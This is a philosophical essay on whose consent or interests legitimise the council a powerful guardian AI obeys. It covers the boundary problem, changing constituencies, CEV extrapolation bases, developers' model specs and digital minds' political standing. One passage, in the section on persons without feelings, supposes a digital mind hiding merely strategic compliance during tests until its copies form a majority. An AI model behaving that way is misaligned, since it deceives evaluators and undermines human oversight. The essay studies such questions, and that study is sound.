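# When the population whose consent grounds an AI's authority changes

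## Consent, interests and the population behind an AI's authority

In political philosophy, legitimacy is a ruler's right to direct other people, not just the power to do so. Most theories base that right on a population, either the people who consented to the ruler's authority or the people whose interests the ruler serves. If a developer wants a powerful AI to obey whoever holds legitimate authority, the AI needs some account of which population makes an authority legitimate. That population can change. Minds that run on computers may join it, groups of people may leave it, and births and deaths replace it completely in little more than a century.

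The running example is a guardian AI, a very capable system that protects humanity from catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, and obeys a council that claims to act for humanity. The council is the AI's principal, the body whose instructions the AI is supposed to follow. The council's constituency is the population whose consent or interests would make the council legitimate. What gives the council the right to direct the AI?

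The AI's obedience to a council does not show whether the council has the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes that right from de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule. When humans generally obey, their obedience is at least some evidence of what they believe. But an AI that obeys whoever sits on the council would also obey usurpers, so its obedience is no evidence of what people believe. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for states that govern through algorithms, and calls the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency".

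The relevant population is the people under the council's authority, whom the AI would protect and sometimes restrain. Similarly, soldiers take orders from a government, but the government's right to give those orders has to come from somewhere else, usually the citizens. This right can be stronger or weaker. For example, someone could accept that the council may stop a pandemic by force but deny that anybody has a duty to obey it.

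### Consent

The most direct justification for authority is that people agreed to it. Locke (1690), in the *Second Treatise of Government*, argued that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody comes under another's political power "without his own consent". This consent works much like a promise. The person who consents takes on a duty to obey and gives the ruler a power to create further duties. For Locke, each person agrees once to join the community, rather than to every law. The majority then decides for the community, which would fall apart at once if it needed everyone's agreement on everything.

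The main weakness of the theory is that hardly anyone has given such consent to any government. The philosopher A. John Simmons agrees with Locke that only real consent creates a duty to obey, and he concludes that most people have no such duty, a position known as philosophical anarchism. A council with authority over billions of people would have at least as much trouble obtaining such consent as an ordinary state.

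Locke's answer was tacit consent, which people give by their conduct. He held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so. Simmons replies that conduct counts as consent only if it meets three conditions: everyone must understand it as consent, it must be clear how and when to give or withhold it, and refusing must not have overly harmful consequences. David Hume had already compared the citizen who stays put to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's comparison does not settle the matter, because people can bind themselves under pressure. A soldier who surrenders to save his life still owes his captors what he promised. But the soldier makes a promise, while a person who keeps living where they were born may not know that they are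 agreeing to anything.

A guardian AI makes tacit consent even harder to defend. Locke allowed dissenters who had consented only tacitly to sell their property and found a new commonwealth in an unclaimed part of the world. A guardian that covers the whole planet leaves no such place. Tacit consent also depends on who is asking. Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a boardroom, proposes a meeting and hears no objection. The board has not consented, because the window washer had no standing to ask. Locke could answer that tacit consent only brings new members under an authority that the founders created by express agreement. But the guardian's authority would then depend entirely on its founding, and so on who took part in it.

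Other philosophers replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give under stated ideal conditions. Immanuel Kant tested a law by asking whether all individuals could have consented to it. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. The approach suits a guardian AI in one respect, because it extends to people whom no one can poll. Simmons objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, that it conflates justifying an arrangement with establishing who has authority. An argument that everyone would have reason to accept an arrangement may show that the arrangement is good, but not that this particular body has authority over these particular people. If ten rival councils all passed the test, an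 AI that relied on it alone would have no way to choose among them.

Hypothetical agreement also depends heavily on how the ideal conditions are defined. A strict definition of "reasonable" produces agreement by excluding many of the people who actually disagree, and the agreement disappears once a looser definition includes them. David Estlund goes further than Kant or Rawls and argues that under certain conditions a refusal to consent is itself invalid. Whoever specifies those conditions for an AI has considerable influence over whose refusals it may ignore.

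### Serving people's interests

Joseph Raz's account of authority does not require consent. On his "service conception", an authority normally has authority over a person when that person would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by acting on their own judgement. The directives should rest on those same reasons, and they replace the person's own weighing of the matter instead of adding one more consideration to it. If the guardian AI's council orders a quarantine, a resident who wants to protect her neighbours but has no access to data on how the disease is spreading will probably protect them better by complying than by guessing. On Raz's account, that is enough to give her a duty to comply, even if she never agreed to the council's authority.

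Authority of this kind covers only the people who would do better by following it, and only the subjects on which they would do better, which is why Raz doubted that states have all the authority they claim. The council might have authority over most people about pandemics, but none over an epidemiologist who knows more than its advisers, and none over anyone about how to raise children. Raz also allows that making some choices oneself is more important than making them well. Even if government psychologists could pick better friends for a man than he would pick for himself, he would have no duty to take their advice.

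The chief objection is that good results seem to be the wrong kind of reason for a right to rule. Stephen Darwall points out that a client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, yet the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. In Thomas Christiano's harsher case, George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run one of their chemical weapons factories because he knows he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. Following their directions serves his aim of slowing production, but it seems perverse to conclude that the Nazis have authority over him. Raz's defenders reply that a power to create duties is different from a right to rule, or that an authority must also be trustworthy.

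Simmons uses a related case against any theory that bases the right to rule on good results. In it, one state annexes another's territory and then governs the inhabitants well. Most people feel that the annexing state still lacks the right to rule them. Defenders of such theories can reply that this reaction comes from experience, since real annexations bring injustice and violence. This defence is weaker for a guardian AI, because a group that quietly took over the council and then used the AI well might cause neither injustice nor violence.

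Democratic theorists look for a middle position. They argue that when people disagree but still need a common decision, a procedure that gives each member an equal say treats everyone as an equal, and anyone who defies the result claims a greater say than the rest. On this view, an elected council would have a better claim to direct the AI than one that had merely governed well. But the argument is about equality among members, so it applies only after someone has decided who the members are.

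### Three roles that a population can play

These theories do not all cover the same people. For a consent theorist or a democrat, the relevant people are those who can agree or vote. In a theory based on interests, everyone whose life can go better or worse counts. Some beings cannot speak for themselves, so someone else speaks for them. A being can have one of these roles without the others.

Children have interests that count and parents who speak for them, but they have no vote. Locke thought that a child is born a subject of no government and stays under a father's authority until old enough to choose a government. He also thought that a foreigner who lives in a country all his life must obey its laws but becomes a member only by an express promise. Some things can vote without having interests. A company can vote the shares it owns in another company, though few people think a company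 has a welfare of its own. Wild animals do have interests, but in most legislatures nobody has the job of speaking for them.

Voting requires some ability to understand and choose, whereas having interests requires only the capacity to fare well or badly. Bowman (2022) reports in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* that Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg would require an AI system to have both agency and patiency, their terms for roughly these two capacities, before it could join an electorate. A being needs no abilities for someone else to speak for it. Gustaf Arrhenius suggests "guardian angels" who would vote on behalf of future people. Someone alive today would have to appoint and dismiss these angels, because future people cannot.

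An instruction to "obey the council that represents humanity" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose voters want the AI to concentrate on dangers of the next ten years, while a slower danger mainly threatens people born a century from now. A council that answers to voters and one that must serve everyone's interests could give the AI opposite orders, and each could claim to represent humanity.

### The boundary problem

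A vote cannot settle who belongs to "the people", because somebody must already have chosen who may take part in it. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected this question, and in 1983 Frederick Whelan called it the boundary problem.

For example, suppose a world has 60 humans and 50 digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether designed from scratch or copied from a human brain), and someone proposes letting digital minds vote. If only the humans take part, and they divide 40 to 20 against, the proposal fails. If everyone takes part and all the digital minds are in favour, it passes by 70 to 40. In both cases, the result preserves the electorate that produced it. The humans and digital minds could first vote on who should take part, but that vote would need an electorate too, and so would any vote before it.

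Whelan concluded that the problem marks a limit of democracy, because the outcome of even a faultless vote depends in part on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who forms the community. Arrhenius disputes this in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, separating democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal. The method needs an electorate before it can start, but the ideal can serve as a standard for judging any electorate, however it came about. This seems right, and it stops the regress in theory, but in practice someone still has to apply the standard and rule on the hard cases, and others can ask who gave them that job. A guardian AI could end up applying the standard itself, and it would then be deciding who its masters answer to.

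Theorists have proposed two main standards. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Dahl called this "very likely the best general principle of inclusion", but he also worried that it had opened Pandora's box, and recalled a Latin American friend telling him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections. Robert Goodin, in a paper in Bowman's collection, accepts much of that conclusion. He argues that electorates based on territory once made sense because people mostly affected their neighbours, which is no longer true. The principle is hard to apply because each decision affects a different set of people and so would need its own electorate, which no one can identify without first predicting the decision's effects. A guardian AI avoids part of this difficulty because a decision about human extinction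 affects everybody, though that includes people who do not exist yet.

Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by an authority's rules, or exposed to its coercion, should have a say in it. It is hard to define who is subject to an authority, even though the principle seems at first to give a more stable electorate, made up of people who live under the same laws. A border guard's threat of force reaches people on the far side of the border, and Goodin and Arrhenius consider several ways of defining who is "subject" to a law and reject them all. The principle also excludes some people whom the all-affected principle includes. People born next century have interests that today's decisions affect, but no one can yet coerce them. If a guardian AI's constituency consists of those it can coerce, the AI can enlarge or shrink that constituency by extending or reducing its reach.

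### What time adds

A constituency that was right at the start can later become the wrong one. Rawls, in his reading of Locke, distinguished "originating consent", which sets up a political authority, from "joining consent", by which people later come under it. Locke required joining consent because he held that no one can bind their children or later descendants by agreement, a difficulty that Hume, Jefferson and Madison also took up. Locke wrote that because new members consent one at a time as they come of age, people don't notice the consent and suppose that they are subjects by birth. If every living person agreed to the guardian AI's council tomorrow, and lifespans stayed as they are, none of them would be alive in about 120 years. The council's claim would then rest entirely on joining consent, which someone would have had to keep seeking from new members.

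Authority based on interests can also lapse, and with less warning, because nobody has to withdraw consent for it to end. It depends on how the council's judgement compares with that of the people it directs, which changes if the people become wiser or the council's judgement gets worse.

States also outlive their citizens, but they depend on each new generation to staff offices, pay taxes and serve in the army, and people who reject a state's authority can refuse. A guardian AI might not need this cooperation. It could keep obeying the same council, chosen under the same rules, long after everyone who authorised it had died.

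Four kinds of change could separate the council from its constituency. New kinds of member may appear, such as digital minds, which people could create or copy in large numbers. Existing members may become enhanced humans, with mental or physical powers deliberately raised well beyond the present range. Part of the population may split from the rest, for instance by founding self-governing settlements in space. And even without new technology, generations succeed one another, so the council will come to govern people who had no part in setting it up.

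## Ways of telling an AI whose consent counts as the population changes

Before the population changes, a developer has to give the guardian AI a way to work out who belongs to the council's constituency. The developer could write a fixed list of the individuals who exist at one date, or an updating description, such as "all living persons", that the AI reapplies at each date. The developer could also specify a chain of succession, in which the AI starts from the first electorate and accepts any change that follows the rules in force at the time. A fourth option is idealised judgment, in which the AI works out what some group of people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

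All of these specifications could cover exactly the same people when the AI starts work. Tests run then would show no difference between the specifications, so a developer might find out only decades later whom the chosen wording leaves out.

Suppose a small world has 100 humans at year 0, all of them in the constituency. Thirty of them have died by year 30. The 70 survivors share the world with 20 humans born on Earth since the start, 20 humans born on Mars and 90 digital minds, all of them adults. The council wants the AI to inspect spacecraft and data centres without notice, and it needs the support of more than half of its constituency. The proposal is supported by 50 of the survivors, 8 of the Earth-born, 2 of the Mars-born and 20 of the digital minds.

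| Specification | Members at year 30 | In favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 70 survivors | 50 | 71% |
| Chain of succession that has admitted only the Earth-born | 90 humans | 58 | 64% |
| Updating description: "all living humans" | 110 humans | 60 | 55% |
| Updating description: "all living persons" | 200 humans and digital minds | 80 | 40% |

No one's opinion changes from row to row, yet the inspection proposal passes comfortably under the fixed list and fails if all persons count. The voting threshold also affects the result. If the council needed two-thirds support, the proposal would pass only under the fixed list.

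### A fixed list

To use a fixed list, the AI needs a register of names, a reliable way to verify the identity of anyone who claims to be on it, and a record of deaths. The main advantage is that the AI needs no theory of what a human or a person is. The list is also hard to pad, because nobody can gain votes by having children or copying digital minds.

The developer still has to decide how the AI should treat the votes of the dead. The proposal's 50 supporters make up 71% of the survivors, but they are one short if the rule requires more than half of the original 100.

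A fixed list gives newcomers no say. At year 30, that excludes 130 of the 200 persons whose ships and computers the AI may search. The list also binds every later generation to the choices of the first, which Locke thought no agreement could do. Power concentrates as members die, which gives members an incentive to want one another dead. When three remain, any two can direct the AI, and when the last one dies, the AI has no constituency and no rule for finding another. A fixed list therefore seems better suited to a task that lasts a few years than to a guardian that might operate for centuries.

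### An updating description

An updating description avoids the problem of a dying electorate, but the AI needs a census at each date and has to understand the words in the description. "All living humans" and "all living persons" cover the same 100 people at year 0, so the founders may not notice that they are choosing between them, but thirty years later the choice determines whether the inspections go ahead.

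Somebody also has to interpret the chosen word, such as "person". The AI could ask what people meant by it in year 0, but those people may never have considered a digital copy of a human brain. It could instead follow how people use the word in year 30, but then anyone able to influence that usage could change whose consent counts.

The result also depends on how many new members there are. If the digital minds joined the 110 humans gradually, with the same share of them in favour, the proposal would lose its majority once 18 of the 90 had joined, with the vote tied at 64 each.

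Counting someone as a member is also different from getting their agreement. Under either description, the Mars-born become members automatically, without anyone asking whether they accept the council. For a consent theorist, the description only identifies whom the council still has to ask.

### A chain of succession

With a chain of succession, the AI lets the existing members decide who is a member. It has to know the founding rules, keep a complete record of later changes, and judge whether each change followed the rules in force at the time. Suppose the original electorate voted to admit people born on Earth, but later motions to admit the Mars-born and the digital minds failed. The constituency then has 90 members, and 58 of them support the inspections.

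If the members had instead admitted the digital minds but not the Mars-born, 78 of 180 members, or 43%, would support the proposal. The AI could therefore receive opposite instructions in two worlds with the same inhabitants and the same opinions, because of votes held decades earlier.

States already work in roughly this way. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "rule of recognition" for the standard by which a legal system's officials identify valid law. In Britain, the standard is roughly that whatever the monarch in Parliament enacts is law. Officials can test a statute against this rule, but there is no higher law against which they can test the rule itself. On Hart's account, the rule exists because officials accept it and use it as a common standard. A guardian AI could stop at such a rule when tracing the council's authority back to its origin.

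But officials can come to accept a new rule without any lawful step from the old one. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to an amendment, but the 1787 constitution provided that it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. An AI that strictly followed the chain of lawful steps would have kept waiting for orders from the old Congress. It could instead follow whatever rule officials currently accept, but then it would also obey the leaders of a successful coup once enough officials had accepted their rule.

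Hart described how legal systems work, not which of them deserve obedience, and a tyranny can also have a rule of recognition. A lawful chain can exclude 110 of the 200 persons for as long as the insiders prefer, or expel existing members. A very capable AI faces a further difficulty. Its own obedience may be a large part of the practice that keeps the rule in existence, so that obedience cannot help it identify the right body.

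### Idealised judgment

All of these methods count what people say they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed instead that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", and handing him box A would not help him.

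The AI would model everyone in its extrapolation base, the set of individuals whose idealised wishes it works out. It would predict how their wishes would change with more knowledge, thought and contact with one another, and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky weighs how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Stopping something should take less agreement than bringing about a specific future. Where the wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer, or shut down safely rather than guess.

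This requires far more knowledge than a census. The AI needs a detailed model of every mind in the base, and its developers need to define phrases such as "knew more", whose meaning is open to dispute. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky later defends the proposal but accepts that it is much too difficult for a first attempt at machine intelligence, and he suggests building an AI with a more limited task first. A guardian AI that obeys a council is closer to that limited system, though its developers could still use idealised judgment to test whether the council is legitimate.

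The 30-year case can't give a percentage for idealised judgment, because the 50 survivors who support the inspections might oppose them on reflection, but it shows that the proposal is incomplete without a date. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from "existing humans". That is a fixed list of 100 people if the AI identifies them only once, at year 0, and an updating description that covers 110 if it identifies them again at year 30. Idealising people's wishes changes how the AI weighs opinions, but someone still has to specify whose opinions count.

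The AI's conclusions are also hard to check. Yudkowsky imagines that the ancient Greeks built such a system, looked at its plans, and were horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They might have overridden it and imposed their own values on everyone who came later. But if they had refused to look, they might have missed an error that destroyed their world. He also warned in 2004 that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. A council that claimed authority from idealised consent would be in much the same position.

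### Why "existing humans"?

Yudkowsky considers several wider bases and rejects them all. He first argues that humans could be wrong to think that other mammals should have a direct influence on the future, and that putting mammals into the base might make that mistake permanent. If including them is right, he argues, humans who thought about it for long enough would see this, and an AI acting on their idealised wishes would include mammals later. He also argues that idealised animals or aliens might want things that humans would deeply regret having allowed. For example, the animals might outvote humans and choose to rule over other suffering animals.

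Yudkowsky recognises that both arguments prove too much, because the people who build the AI could use them to justify extrapolating only themselves. They could say that including the rest of humanity might be wrong, since some of those people's idealised wishes might be horrifying, and that they could add everyone else later if that turned out to be right.

Yudkowsky therefore relies mainly on the argument that living humans can withdraw their support. They can oppose the project or fight over who controls it, whereas other mammals and the dead cannot. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who is dead and cannot complain if the AI leaves him out. "The people who are still alive" is also a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. Yudkowsky regards it as a Schelling point, an option people can converge on because it stands out to all of them.

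But infants and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI cannot withdraw support either. Yudkowsky includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. He adds that their relatives might object and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons apply equally to any digital minds that are already alive and have wishes of their own. By year 30, such minds might also run much of the economy and be able to withdraw support, in which case the argument that favoured a human base at year 0 would favour a wider one.

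The claim that humans can include others later also depends on what idealised humans would choose. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 90% of humanity, even after idealisation, would accept a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. His remedy is a check by those who contributed to the project:

- The AI works out a plan from everyone's idealised wishes. The idealised wishes of the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, then approve or reject the plan as a whole.
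- If they reject it, the AI recalculates, leaving out any idealised decision-making that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and a second rejection shuts the AI down.

This protects artificial people only if the contributors care about them. It also gives the people who built the AI a veto that nobody else has. (Thomas Cederborg identified a separate weakness, in how a small hostile minority could exploit one method of bargaining between idealised wishes.)

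### The case for including all sentient beings

Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* argues that the base should include every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. Moret compares the human-only base with one that contains only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. The idealised chief executive might turn out to care about everyone equally, but few people would accept that as a reason to leave everyone else out. Moret thinks animals and digital minds would take an even bigger risk by relying on humans, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves. He cites factory farming as evidence. The potential harm is also larger, since digital minds may be easy to copy and their suffering may be hard to detect.

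Part of the disagreement between Moret and Yudkowsky is about which mistake would be easier to correct. Yudkowsky worries that wrongly including a group would give it lasting influence, whereas humans could still correct a wrongful exclusion. Moret replies that they would do so only if their idealised selves cared enough about those they had left out. He thinks a being should be in the base if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient. Moret seems right that the future goodwill of those included is weak protection for those left out. But his rule could admit very large numbers of beings that turn out to have no experiences, and they might outweigh those that do.

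Moret also specifies how the base should change. At each moment the AI acts on the idealised wishes of the beings that exist then, and after each action it adds any new beings to the base. He rejects the rule of satisfying whoever will exist after the action, because an AI following it could create enormous numbers of easily satisfied digital minds and then serve only them. Under his version, the existing members' idealised wishes determine which minds are created, and those wishes take into account that the newcomers will join the base. He expects the members not to want minds that would take over. This is plausible when the new minds would threaten everyone, but less so when some members expect the newcomers to take their side.

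Moret also answers Yudkowsky's other arguments. If ignoring powerless humans is unfair, so is ignoring powerless animals. Simplicity is a poor reason for choosing a base, because extrapolating one person's wishes would be simpler still. Predators might bring violent preferences into the base, but it would also include their potential victims, who would strongly oppose those preferences.

Moret is less confident that anyone should try to build such a system. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge whether they were suffering. Pressing for a wider base could also provoke a backlash from people who want a human-only one and leave animals and digital minds worse off than before. He concludes that there are very strong moral reasons for including all sentient beings, though other considerations could outweigh them.

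### Is any boundary a clear focal point?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Arbital that none of the possible boundaries is a strong Schelling point. He imagines five people with different proposals. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now alive, while Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants people weighted by their current influence. Dennis would include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to future generations. Each can argue for their proposal, but none has an argument strong enough that the others must give way.

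Christiano also questions whether equal weights would prevent conflict. If the aim is to keep everyone cooperating, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, who are the people best placed to obstruct the project. Christiano accepts that advanced AI will create enough wealth that people who just want happy, normal lives won't need to fight over shares. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those preferences conflict however rich everyone becomes.

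The reply on Arbital referred Christiano to the arguments for including everyone and for the contributors' check, but added that they probably wouldn't satisfy him. Defenders of equal weights could add that a rule only has to be easier to agree on than its rivals. "One living human, one share" is short and easy to verify, while any formula that rewards influence invites people to keep claiming larger shares. This is a reasonable argument for equal weights among humans, but it doesn't show that powerful people would accept them.

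Christiano's objection also raises a problem for basing membership on the ability to withdraw support. If that ability gives someone a place in the base, a greater ability would seem to justify a larger share. The AI would then be following the balance of power instead of legitimate authority.

### What developers' current texts specify

AI companies already publish documents about whom their models should obey. The current version of Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri describes the constitution's "principal hierarchy", which ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), and operators' instructions above users'.

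Anthropic also limits this obedience by saying that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To follow this instruction, Claude needs some view of what makes power legitimate. The hierarchy doesn't provide one, because it ranks a company and its customers without specifying a population whose consent gave them their positions.

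OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" among five underlying values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* identifies these humans as users, developers and OpenAI itself. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what remains. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

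OpenAI explains this arrangement in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair concern, but the arrangement leaves humanity as the intended beneficiary of the company's work, with no place in the chain of command. In the 30-year case, under either company's ranking, that company would stay at the top whether the world contained 100 persons or 200. Its own rules of succession would determine who spoke for it at year 30.

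Abiri mainly objects that no public authorised these arrangements. He thinks Anthropic wrote its constitution thoughtfully and in good faith, but he distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, since publishing a document does not make its writers accountable to the people it affects. He acknowledges that someone has to decide, but denies that this gives the decision democratic authority.

Abiri also argues that Anthropic knows public participation is possible. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to invite a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The resulting text overlapped roughly 50% with Anthropic's own version and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri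 complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. The experiment shows that a public process can produce a usable text with different priorities, but the overlap figure does not show how much the differences matter in practice.

A dispute with the US Department of Defense tested the limits of such documents. Anthropic had said that its constitution does not necessarily apply to models for the military. In February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Abiri notes that these restrictions came from Anthropic's contract, not its constitution. He concludes that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should settle such questions, which should not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. But the department was itself part of an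 elected government, so an AI told to obey "democratic authority" would still have to know which public body was entitled to decide.

Abiri proposes that democratic publics should help draft the documents that govern AI training, but leaves open what form this should take. The organisers would first have to choose which public to consult. The 2023 experiment consulted only Americans, although Claude operates in dozens of countries. A sample drawn the same way at year 30 would include the Mars-born or the digital minds only if someone had already decided they belonged.

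## Digital minds: who is admitted and how copies are counted

Someone has to decide whether digital minds belong in the council's constituency and, if they do, how many members a mind and its copies count as.

### Whose interests count, and who can act

The all-affected and all-subjected principles both define inclusion by a being's relation to a decision. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that this relation doesn't determine who is included until we also specify which kinds of beings the principles apply to.

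The all-affected principle gives a say to everything whose interests a decision affects. If having an interest only means being organised towards a goal, then trees, viruses and chess programs have interests that a government can promote or damage, and each of them would get a say. Hardly anyone accepts this, so people who use the principle must have a narrower idea of which interests count. They could count only the interest in leading a life of one's own choosing. That excludes chess programs, but it also excludes young children and some people with intellectual disabilities, and it implies that their interests deserve no political attention. Counting the interests of every conscious being would include children and many animals, along with any conscious digital minds.

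The all-subjected principle has a similar gap. On one reading, a being is subject to the law whenever the law treats it as a legal person. Legal systems have given that status to rivers in India and New Zealand, so a legislature could change the electorate by granting or denying legal personhood to AI systems. On a stricter reading, the law's subjects are those over whom it claims legitimate authority, which makes sense only for beings that can follow the law and judge whether it is legitimate. Following the law in this sense means obeying it because it is the law, which is different from avoiding a danger, as people do when they avoid stepping off tall buildings. A digital mind that merely adjusted its behaviour to avoid penalties would be treating the law only as a danger to avoid.

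Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg require both patiency (having interests that count) and agency for a vote. The usual reasons for giving people a vote support this. A vote gives people control over decisions that affect them, which is no use to a being that can't exercise control. It also protects their freedom, which matters only to a being with an interest in being free. A digital mind that could suffer but not deliberate would therefore need a trustee instead of a vote. A mind that could reason about justice but felt nothing is a harder case, but it would be excluded if patiency requires consciousness.

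### Persons without feelings

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a mind without sentience could be a full member of the political community. They start from Rawls's later work, in which people count as full and equal members of society because they have two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them to cases and acting from a commitment to them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, which means forming, revising and pursuing a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. Rawls wanted people with different religions and philosophies to be able to accept this account, so he kept disputed theories of the mind out of it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the account therefore cannot require sentience.

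Understanding and applying principles seem to be purely cognitive, so the difficult part of the first power is commitment, which is hard to tell apart from mere compliance in a machine. Rawls drew the distinction to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and defect when the balance of power shifts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that what matters is how reliably the commitment holds as circumstances change, rather than how it feels. They suggest that developers could test an AI system by simulating votes that place it sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. They mention but set aside the possibility that a system may recognise a test and behave differently. That possibility is important here because a digital mind that complied only for convenience would have strong reason to hide this until its copies formed a majority.

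To illustrate the second power, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an artist who cares about her work and not at all about her own happiness, but who still has a conception of the good. An AI system might similarly devote itself to scientific research, and an income would help it by paying for computing power. A critic will say that nothing can be good for a machine that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that this objection depends on one contested theory of welfare, and that other theories count achievements or satisfied desires without requiring any feeling. They also address the worry that an AI system gets its values from training. They reply that humans get theirs from upbringing, and that what matters is being able to revise them. This reply is weaker for minds that someone has designed to agree, since the designer could remove the ability to revise their values.

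Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that any current AI system has both powers, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. If someone did, they see four possible responses:

- Revise Rawls's account by adding sentience as a requirement.
- Reject the account and adopt one that takes sides on disputed questions about the mind.
- Extend the account, so that artificial persons have the same rights and duties as humans.
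- Rethink the account, accepting artificial persons as persons but working out afresh what they and humans owe each other.

They tentatively favour rethinking. They argue against revision by imagining an AI system that has both moral powers and, after an upgrade, becomes about as sentient as a shrimp. If citizenship required only some sentience, the system would go from having no more standing than a chair to being a citizen, although nothing relevant to citizenship had changed. If standing rose with the degree of sentience, a human who felt unusually little pleasure or pain would count for less than other humans. Rejection would mean giving up on an account that people with different beliefs could share. Extension would mean overlooking large differences between humans and AI systems, such as what each needs to continue existing and why each would want to cooperate.

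A sentientist, who thinks that moral standing depends on sentience, can reply that a decision against a human may make her life worse in a way that she feels, while a decision against a mind without experiences makes some of its projects fail but causes no suffering. Equal votes would therefore let such minds make others suffer just to keep their own projects from failing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would object that the law should be neutral on whether welfare requires feeling. The sentientist can answer that giving unfeeling minds equal votes isn't neutral either, because it gives their goals the same weight as a human's pain.

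Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a stronger argument from cooperation. Suppose unfeeling minds work alongside humans, keep to fair rules and help produce a surplus. The humans then refuse them any share because they feel nothing, and no argument the minds offer can change this. Unlike a tractor, which also contributes to a harvest, these minds can ask for reasons and give them. This is a good case for hearing such minds out, and perhaps for giving them a share of what they produce. It seems a weaker case for giving them an equal vote on decisions where other beings' suffering is the main thing at stake.

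The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite, would avoid the dispute by building only AI systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, this precaution isn't enough, because a system that clearly lacked experiences could still be a person.

### Equal status without an equal vote

Digital minds could matter as much as humans do without each being entitled to an equal vote, as is already true of children. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that if two beings function the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. But they add that equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect. A hospital might give a life-saving treatment to a younger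 patient because she would benefit from it for longer, without implying that an older patient matters less. Similarly, they think a law could discourage the illegal mass production of minds by limiting the political power of the minds produced.

Humans have their own reason not to tie votes to moral status. Bostrom and Shulman think some digital minds could have a higher moral status than humans, or much stronger interests. If votes depended on either, humans could end up with a minority of the votes.

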